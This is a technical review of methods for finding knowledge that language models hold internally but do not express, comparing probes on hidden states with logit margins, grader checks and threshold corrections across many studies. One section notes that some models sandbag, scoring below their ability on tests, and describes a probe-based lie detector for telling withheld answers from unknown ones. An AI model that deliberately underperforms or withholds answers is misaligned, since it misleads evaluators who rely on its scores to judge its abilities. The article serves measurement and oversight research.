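# Detecting knowledge that language models hold but do not use: internal representations compared with output scores

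## What an output score measures and where knowledge can be lost

Unused knowledge in a language model is information that researchers can recover from the model's internal states or from the written record of a run, but that the final answer or action does not reflect. Much of the literature calls it hidden or latent knowledge. In all these terms, "knowledge" means only that a stated procedure can extract the information. It does not imply belief or awareness.

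Benchmarks test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a fixed set of questions. Most report an outcome score, which grades only the final answer or end state. A wrong answer scores zero whether the model holds no trace of the fact or its internal numbers clearly favour the right answer.

### From the question to the grade

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, use the question "Is Sting a police officer?" to illustrate the problem. The right answer is no. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines each list with information from earlier tokens, does further calculations and adds the result to the list. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Azaria and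 Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, studied two models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state.

The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state at the final layer. The output layer multiplies this hidden state by a fixed set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. In the Sting example, "yes" has a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "he" 0.02. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change these probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit margin, here the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", is the natural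 logarithm of 0.70/0.20, or about 1.25.

Decoding selects a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it answers "yes" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "no" about one time in five. The chosen token is added to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next one. Once the reply is complete, a grader, often a short script, looks for the answer in it and compares that answer with the answer key.

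### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's hidden states to predict some property, such as whether an answer is right. In the Sting example, the probe takes the hidden state after the answer "yes" and assigns a 0.9 probability that this answer is wrong, which contradicts the model's output.

A probe's scores and a model's logits are on different scales, so comparing them requires a measure that ignores scale, usually AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Suppose a method scores a model's two right answers 0.9 and 0.4 and its two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect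 ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all four would leave it at 0.75. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, the method would label all four answers as right, and two of those labels would be wrong.

### Where correct information drops out

A model's correct information can be lost at five points between the hidden states and the grade. These are easiest to explain working back from the grader.

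A grader can fail to recognize a correct answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes this problem in ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions whose grading script accepts only the string "The answer is X." The models mostly put the letter in brackets, so the script discarded those replies and substituted random guesses. Accepting both formats raised a Llama model's score from 0.448 to 0.743 on the same stored outputs. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar problem with numbers, where "15.0" did not match "15". In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers to open-ended questions and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the pattern-matching grader in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) could not parse 47.4% of the replies from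 a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, against 1.3% for the largest Gemma 3 model, so a ranking of the two partly measures how well they follow the expected format.

A bias towards one answer word can override the evidence. Suppose the logit margin falls whenever the true answer is "no", but the wording of the prompt raises the margin for "yes" by a constant amount larger than that fall. The model then always answers "yes", although the margins still rank the questions well. Azaria and Mitchell found that a model they asked to label statements favoured the token "true" throughout, so they compared each statement's ratio of "true" to "false" with the average ratio. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, moved the cut-off until half the predictions fell on each side, which raised accuracy by about 5% on average. *When Do Internal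 Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines an extreme case in detail, a small model that answers YES to everything.

Sometimes decoding never produces the right answer. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back, so an early word can leave no likely continuation that is true. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. The sentence could truthfully end "of the nine bodies that astronomers listed as planets in the late twentieth century", but that is an unusual thing to write. Repeated sampling does not always recover the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models. For 9%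 of the questions, the right answer was absent from all 1,000, yet a probe scored it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it by hand. This shows recognition of a supplied answer, which is weaker than recall.

The output layer may not use the information. The margin between "yes" and "no" depends only on the hidden state's component along one direction, the difference between the two tokens' output weights. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can hold much other information at right angles to that direction without affecting the margin. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports what may be such a case. Its test items describe worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the described evidence with at least 0.969 accuracy, while the models' own yes-or-no answers scored between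 0.350 and 0.525. A bias toward one word is hard to rule out for some of the models, since answering "no" to every item would score exactly 0.525. Such a bias cannot explain the score of 0.350, which is lower than a model would get by always answering "yes" or always answering "no".

The output layer can also miss the information on a multiple-choice question, because it produces a letter and the model must first match the option it favours to that letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats judging the options and matching one to a letter as two stages of the computation. The second stage can fail even when the first succeeds. When Villuri and colleagues asked a 4-billion-parameter model to answer B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, its margin reached an AUROC of 0.03 in one layout, an almost perfectly reversed ranking that changing the cut-off can't correct.

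Finally, a model can fail to use information from an earlier state in its later reasoning or actions. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares the same weights with this thinking mode on and off, using a probe that detects errors in the working. With thinking off, 29.1% of final answers were correct on clean problems and 27.9% on problems with a planted error. With thinking on, those shares fell to 12.8% and 1.2%. The probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.004, so errors remained about as detectable as before, but the model did not use that information to improve its answers, despite writing roughly five times as much text. Replies that long can also hit a length limit or confuse a grader, and either would lower the score too. The equivalent failure for an agent, a model that works through a task using tools such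 as a browser or a file system, is to open the file that holds the answer and then submit something else.

### Why the difference matters

A model that lacks a fact needs training or a source to look it up in, while a model that holds the fact but doesn't use it needs better elicitation. Elicitation includes any method that gets more out of the model as it is, such as adding worked examples to the prompt or correcting a cut-off. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have encoded 95 to 98% of the facts in its test, but fail to recall 26 to 34% of the facts when they answer directly and 11 to 12% when they reason first. On those figures, teaching the models the facts they lack would remove only a small part of the failures. However, more exposure to a stored fact in training might well make it easier to retrieve, since the paper finds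 that recall depends on how popular a fact is.

This confusion most affects estimates of what a model can do. A developer who tests for a dangerous skill and sees a low score may conclude that the model lacks the skill, when a different prompt or a little further training could bring it out. Some models also sandbag, or score below their ability on a test. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, points out that outputs alone cannot show whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't know it. Dingeto's method presents a question with candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one it represents as correct. Across eight models, the method identified known answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for items the models did not know and 0.25 for chance. After unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model,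 the reading dropped to the level of an unknown item.

An evaluator can also err in the opposite direction, by treating a right answer found by a probe as a working ability. This overstates what the model does in practice, because finding the answer with a probe does not mean that the model gives it to a user.

### The origin of the claim

The idea that models know more than they show developed between 2022 and 2024. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. They used no labelled answers, and the direction reached 71.2% accuracy on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after correction for word bias. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier that told true statements from false ones with 71 to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, on topics absent from its training data.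 *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported a 40% difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of generated answers for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. That figure overstates the probe's advantage, because judging a finished sentence is easier than writing one and random guessing gets half the judgements right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers per question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including questions that the model mostly got wrong. But a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than the logits.

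Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested the claim with stricter comparisons and narrowed it. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports it. In models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the text output did. But Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that on standard tests a model's own hidden states predict whether its answer will be right about as well as a different model's hidden states do, which suggests that such probes mostly pick up how hard the question is. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, compared a hidden-state direction with the best reading of the output in 12 models on three knowledge benchmarks, and the output did better in all 36 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, however,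 a separate benchmark on which Li and colleagues had measured their gap, the hidden states did better in 11 of the 12 models.

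## Defining knowledge that a model holds but does not express

Studies of hidden knowledge disagree partly because they test different claims. One is that a probe can find the right answer in a model's hidden states even though no known prompt gets the model to give it. Another is that a new prompt can get the right answer from a model that usually gets the question wrong. Researchers therefore need a definition that specifies which claim they are testing.

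### Decodable, usable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from a hidden state. It is usable if the model can state it or act on it under some realistic condition, such as a different prompt or time to reason. It is used if it affects the model's answer in a given case.

In the Sting example, the probe that reads "no" from the hidden state shows only that the answer is decodable. If the model answers "no" when someone rewords the question, the answer is also usable. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change that information inside the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

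A probe may decode an answer from a model's hidden states even if the model cannot use that answer. Hidden states carry a lot of information about the input text, so a probe with enough training data could learn to work out an answer that the model never works out. A failed probe does not show that the model lacks the information, either. As Liu and colleagues note, a model may use information that a probe does not find, and a linear probe can miss anything that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

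Published definitions of "knowing" differ in whether they refer to a model's hidden states or to its behaviour. Villuri and colleagues define it as decodability. A model knows a verdict to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from a hidden state, and expresses the verdict to the degree that someone could predict it from the model's answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* defines "encoding" and "knowing" a fact by behaviour, so its tests also work on models whose internals outsiders cannot access. A model "encodes" a fact if most of its replies are correct on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. It "knows" the fact if most of its replies are correct on each of four questions, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first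 gig at the Boardwalk club.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would meet the standard for encoding (passing at least one of two prompts) 96% of the time, but the standard for knowing (passing all four) only 41% of the time. Real results are not independent, and the encoding prompts are easier by design, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. The paper's test of reasoning provides better evidence that stored facts are usable. With reasoning, models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know when they answered directly.

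Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the same effect with repeated sampling. They took three models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off, drew up to 100 answers to each factual question, and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised that count for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so breaking a problem into steps can't explain much of the gain. The researchers also replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The filler contained no facts, so the model must already have held the information behind the extra correct answers. A single copy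 of the sentence helped less, which suggests the extra computation matters.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a way that applies equally to outputs and hidden states. They use a scoring function to assign a number to every plausible answer to a question, including different phrasings of the same answer. They do not rely on a single reply, because replies vary with the wording of the question and the decoding method.

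The measure K is the share of all correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. When a fact has several question wordings, K is the average of this share over them. A stricter measure, K\*, equals 1 if the scoring function ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

Except in how it treats ties, K is the same as an AUROC calculated separately for each question. An AUROC over a whole dataset can be high merely because a probe separates easy questions from hard ones, and Ashuach and colleagues suspect that many probes do this. Difficulty is the same for all the answers to one question, so it can't raise K.

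An external scoring function may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, whereas an internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function satisfies this condition:

average K of the internal function > highest average K of any external function + Δ

The margin Δ rules out differences that could be due to chance. In practice, the difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

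In the worked example, Gemma 2 9B is asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
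| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong candidate except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Volvo Buses" ranks last and adds no correctly ordered pairs, so K is 3/8.

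Multiplying probabilities penalises long answers. The length-normalised version corrects for this by taking the *n*th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens. Here the correction raises the score of "BMW Group" just above that of "Volvo", and K falls to 2/8.

For P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer and ask whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to the option meaning "correct". "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong candidates, and "Volvo" scores higher than two. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a miss, so K is 5/8.

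The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K\* is 1. Like AUROC, K does not depend on a cut-off. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, this probe would reject all six candidates, since its highest score is 0.465.

K also depends on which candidate answers are compared. If "Volvo" and "BMW engines" were the only candidates, all four methods would score 1, so the researchers drew candidates from the model's own answers, which tend to include plausible mistakes such as "BMW".

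### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B with questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The candidate answers to each question were the model's greedy answer and its 1,000 sampled answers. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it.

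Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, marked the candidates as correct or incorrect. The researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. High accuracy was easier to reach because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. Of the answers the model marked correct, about 91% were correct for manufacturers and 100% for record labels. Marking errors matter most for K\*, since a single error can change it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

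The researchers trained a linear probe on 2,000 labelled question-answer pairs about different people, products and works, and checked whether it could have learned useful facts from those pairs. In a test with Qwen3-32B where guessing scores 50%, the probe scored 64%. Classifiers that saw only the text, or simple averages of its token representations, scored between 49% and 51%. Memorised facts are therefore an unlikely explanation for the probe's score, but 64% is still far from a reliable reading of the truth.

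The probe had a higher K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The gap averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. These are relative differences, so a K of 0.70 is 40% higher than a K of 0.50. A smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, had a gap of 12.5%. The researchers left out about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct. Every method would have had a perfect K on these questions, so including them would have made the relative gaps somewhat smaller.

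For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the true answer first. The 9% falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the true answer a probability below 1%.

How surprising this is depends on the number of candidates. A random ranking would put the true answer first one time in six with six candidates, as in the Volvo example, and one time in 200 with 200 candidates. The judge graded about 315,000 different answers to the spouse questions, an average of more than 200 per question, so luck can explain very little of the result there. It could explain more for questions with only a few candidates.

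### What the ranking is worth in practice

The researchers then measured how much the probe could improve accuracy. They selected the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples and compared this with simpler selection methods.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
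| Highest probe score after adding the true answer | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on the greedy answer by 2.5 percentage points, but choosing by probability gained 1.1 points without it, which leaves a difference of 1.4 points. The comparison omits P(True), the best external method in every K comparison, so the benefit of internal access may be smaller than that. The 32.0% figure reflects how much accuracy the models lose by failing to produce the right answer. It can't be reached in use, because someone would have to supply the answer first.

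A large gap in K did not mean a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap, 57%, but its accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap of the three, and its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%.

The two measures can diverge because K counts every pair, whereas accuracy depends only on the top answer. Suppose a question has two correct and three wrong candidate answers, which make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A model that ranks them correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct puts three pairs in the right order, and its top answer is correct. A model that ranks them wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong puts four pairs in the right order, but its top answer is wrong. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could answer better should therefore report top-answer accuracy as well as K.

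### The comparison with every external method

The definition requires an internal method to beat every possible external method, but the study tried only three external ones. Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge. But a better external method might also find more, which would shrink the gap. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 40%.

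The size of the gap depends on which external methods are used. Llama's gap is small largely because P(True) worked well on it, and it would have been considerably larger if the study had used only the two answer probabilities as external methods. The study also used one wording per question, although its definition averages over many. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that the right prompt could bring out some apparently hidden knowledge.

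A decoder trained on the full set of logits would also count as external. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of the information in hidden states remains in the logits. On the yes-or-no logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the logits already contained most of the supposedly hidden information.

Hidden states can add little when the output baseline is strong. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several signals from the output and tested whether adding hidden states improved the prediction of errors. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the output baseline was already close to perfect. These figures measure error detection across questions, so they do not directly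 change the 40% gap in K, but they show why hidden states need to be compared with a strong output baseline.

The probe also had the advantage of learning from 2,000 labelled examples, while the three external methods used the model without further training. Liu and colleagues examined this problem by fine-tuning GPT2-XL, an older language model, on correct question-answer pairs and comparing its answers with a probe on the original model. The probe was 1.7% more accurate on one dataset, but the fine-tuned model was 6.9% and 4.0% more accurate on the other two.

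### Recognising an answer and producing one

P(True) and the probe in *Inside-Out* both score an answer already supplied, whereas the answer probability measures how likely the model is to produce that answer. Because P(True) was always the best external method, the 40% gap compares two ways of recognising an answer. Recognition being easier than production therefore can't explain the gap, but the gap also doesn't show that the models could have produced the answers.

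The finding about unsampled answers does compare recognition with production. An answer can be missing from 1,000 samples, yet the model's output can still show that it recognizes the answer when asked about it. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in Gemma's samples, but P(True) gave it 0.980, tied for the highest score, although the method did not separate it from "BMW Group". Showing the model a candidate answer and asking whether it is correct takes little compute and can reveal such cases.

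*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found a similar difference in models' ordinary replies. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they picked it from a list. A multiple-choice test and an open question can therefore give different results for the same fact.

A model can also recognize the correct answer by ruling out the alternatives. It might hold enough information to reject Stellantis as the maker of a bus without holding the name of the real manufacturer. Elimination is less likely to produce a perfect ranking when there are many plausible candidates, which is another reason to prefer K over a test of single true or false statements.

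### When the probe and the output disagree

K also does not distinguish a disagreement between two confident answers from one between a confident answer and a near guess. Liu and colleagues classify disagreements by the probability that the probe and the model's output each give to the correct answer, dividing each scale at one third and two thirds.

| | Output confident and wrong | Output uncertain | Output confident and right |
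|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confident and right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confident and wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

In model confabulation, the model outputs a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe has low confidence in any answer. The probe may score slightly higher on average only because its confidence is better calibrated, meaning that answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since the probe doesn't clearly identify the right answer either.

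Heterogeneity means that the probe and the output do well on different questions. The probe can have higher overall accuracy even though the output is better on many individual questions.

In the cases labelled "deception", such as the Sting example, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues took the label from earlier work and make no claim about intent. A gap between a probe and an output does not by itself show that a model is deliberately withholding an answer.

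The researchers applied this scheme to GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. Probes were more accurate than outputs in all six comparisons, by less than 1 point to more than 20. Most of the disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where the probes also made many confident errors. The models' outputs on CREAK were 50.4% and 51.1% accurate, close to guessing. A bias towards "true" or "false" could produce such scores, and Liu and colleagues believe that better prompts would change the results on CREAK in particular.

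The output can also contain information that the probe misses. For GPT-J on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the output was 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate. Combining the two in a weighted average raised accuracy to 90.5%.

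## Checking the grader, the output probabilities and repeated samples first

Without access to hidden states, an evaluator can check a low score by regrading the replies, comparing the output probabilities, changing the prompt or drawing more samples. These checks usually require fewer resources than a probe, and they can recover most of what a probe would find. Villuri and colleagues applied most of them to one set of 1,200 logic questions.

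Each question lists premises and a candidate conclusion and asks whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. The researchers took 30 patterns of argument, each written out in 20 subject areas. They used each of the 600 arguments twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differs by a single edit. Most edits reverse the conclusion's meaning, but a few swap two parts of the sentence, so the invalid conclusion uses the same words as the valid one.

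Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions and so scored exactly 50%. The researchers also tested the versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Questions where YES outscores NO | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
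| Accuracy of the margin with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin, from unrounded figures | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

### Regrade the stored replies

The 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the grader marked all of them incorrect. The model was right in 93.7% of the other 1,087. Reading a sample of the rejected replies would reveal this problem in minutes.

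Researchers have to repeat the check for every combination of model and benchmark. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the pattern-matching grader failed to parse 25.2% of replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only 0.1% of its replies on the easier ARC Challenge.

A grader's fallback rule for unreadable replies also needs checking. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* examines PMC-VQA, a benchmark whose script matches every reply to one of the options, even after finding a clear answer. For unreadable replies, this matching alone raised the accuracy of the Pixtral model by 9.7 percentage points. For a Llama model, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 153 of 600 questions. Changing the fallback rule is therefore a poor fix. On MathVista, another benchmark, a similar matching rule appeared to add 10 points when applied to raw replies, but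 only 0.9 points when applied after a language model had extracted the answers.

Long reasoning makes extraction harder because a reply may mention several candidate answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes having the model generate a short final answer after its long response. This gave higher scores than handwritten extraction rules and did better in human evaluation. But it runs the model again, so the new answer could differ from the one in the stored reply.

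### Restrict the model to the allowed answers

If a model often replies in the wrong format, an evaluator can ignore the text and compare only the logits of the allowed answers. For the logic questions, the evaluator takes whichever of YES and NO has the higher logit. This raised the 8B model's score from 84.8% to 94.3%, so its problem was the format. It didn't help the 0.6B model, which gave YES the higher logit on every question.

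First-token scoring always returns an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives two examples. If the reply begins "I believe", its first token is not one of the options. If the reply is "A possible answer could be C", its first token is an article that looks like option A.

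Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, measured how badly this can go wrong. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, which the models tended to follow first. In one case, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A", and the five numbers together received about five parts in a trillion. The scoring method rescaled those five probabilities to add up to 1 and returned a forecast.

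Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts had an AUROC of 0.493, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC rose to 0.615. Even then, the forecasts had a slightly higher squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the allowed answers' first tokens. If the total is usually below one half, the model is usually more likely to begin with something other than an allowed answer. The evaluator should also check that the options begin with different tokens, since some tokenizers give them all the same first token.

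A low total probability for the answer words is a warning sign, but comparing those words may still rank answers well. The widely used library lm-polygraph computes P(True) from the probability of "True" at a point where Qwen3 models usually write a letter or a bracketed label. On TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.473. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same point gave 0.860, even though the two words together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. A researcher who compared a probe with the library's default score could easily mistake this error for a large amount of hidden knowledge.

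Options that are phrases raise another problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described for GPT-2 and GPT-3. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which means much the same but is not on the list, and "puddle" can then beat "whirlpool bath". The researchers divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in:

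score = P(option | question) / P(option | lead-in)

Scoring each answer option by how much the question raises its probability can favour an option even if its wording is rare. This method raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a science test, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of sentence endings.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change which option scores highest if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25 and the unlisted strings have 0.10, giving the whole 0.10 to the second option would raise it only to 0.35.

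### Rank the cases by logit margin

The 0.6B model's logit margin for YES was positive on every question but tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, which is why the AUROC was 0.887. Measuring this requires an answer key but no training.

The threshold offset measures how far the margins as a whole lie from zero, where the answer flips. Villuri and colleagues calculate it by dividing the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins. For the 0.6B model it was +4.6, so ordinary variation between questions never produced a NO.

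To test whether such offsets explain failures more widely, the researchers ran five models with three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful words as labels, accuracy fell as the size of the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Accuracy was at chance beyond an offset of about 2.

Part of this relationship is automatic, because a model whose margins all have the same sign must give the same answer every time. The comparison with AUROC is more informative. For each model, the spread in accuracy across prompts was two to eight times the spread in the margins' AUROC, so most of the sensitivity to wording came from the offset.

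Measuring the margin requires the probabilities of both answer words. Anyone can compute these for a model with public weights, but some commercial services don't provide them. At the time of the *MORABLES* (2025) tests, OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but no token probabilities were available for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or o3-mini.

### Fit one threshold on held-out data

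If the margins rank the questions well but all lie on one side of zero, moving the cut-off should raise accuracy. Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off on 29 of the 30 argument patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. The cut-off averaged 2.93, so under the corrected rule the answer is YES only when the model gives YES at least about 19 times the probability of NO (*e*^2.93 ≈ 19). Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%.

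No single cut-off could do much better. Suppose the margins for valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width. The researchers measured a separation of 1.72 standard deviations between the two groups. With Φ as the share of a normal distribution below a given value, this separation implies:

AUROC = Φ(1.72/√2) ≈ 0.89

best accuracy = Φ(1.72/2) ≈ 0.81

Both figures match the experiment, so the remaining errors come from overlap between the two groups, which a threshold cannot remove.

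Placing the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81.0% and needed no labelled examples, but this required knowing that half the conclusions were valid. On a test with an unknown mix of answers, the same method could introduce a new bias.

A threshold also has to be refitted for each prompt. When the researchers applied one phrasing's threshold to another, accuracy was 77 to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63 to 75% if the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. The test set must include both questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no". In one experiment in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the right answer was always "yes", and the fitted correction moved the threshold so that more answers became "yes". This raises the score without showing that the margins separate the two kinds of question.

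Researchers were correcting answer-word bias before the debate about hidden knowledge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were common in the prompt's examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training data. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. To estimate the bias without labelled data, they replaced the review with "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave this input a 61.8% probability of being positive, and they rescaled the probabilities so that "positive" and "negative" were equally likely for it.

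On the logic questions, this older method reached only 55.9%. The estimated offset changed by up to two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, so the bias seems to depend on having a real argument in the prompt.

The evidence does not support blaming the bias towards YES on the later training that makes models agreeable. The 0.6B model already had an offset of +2.6 before this training, while the 4B model had almost none.

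### Add worked examples

Villuri and colleagues then put four solved questions in the prompt and left the threshold alone. The 0.6B model's accuracy rose to 81.4%, and it now answered YES 564 times and NO 556 times. (This test had 1,120 questions, because the examples came from two of the 30 patterns.)

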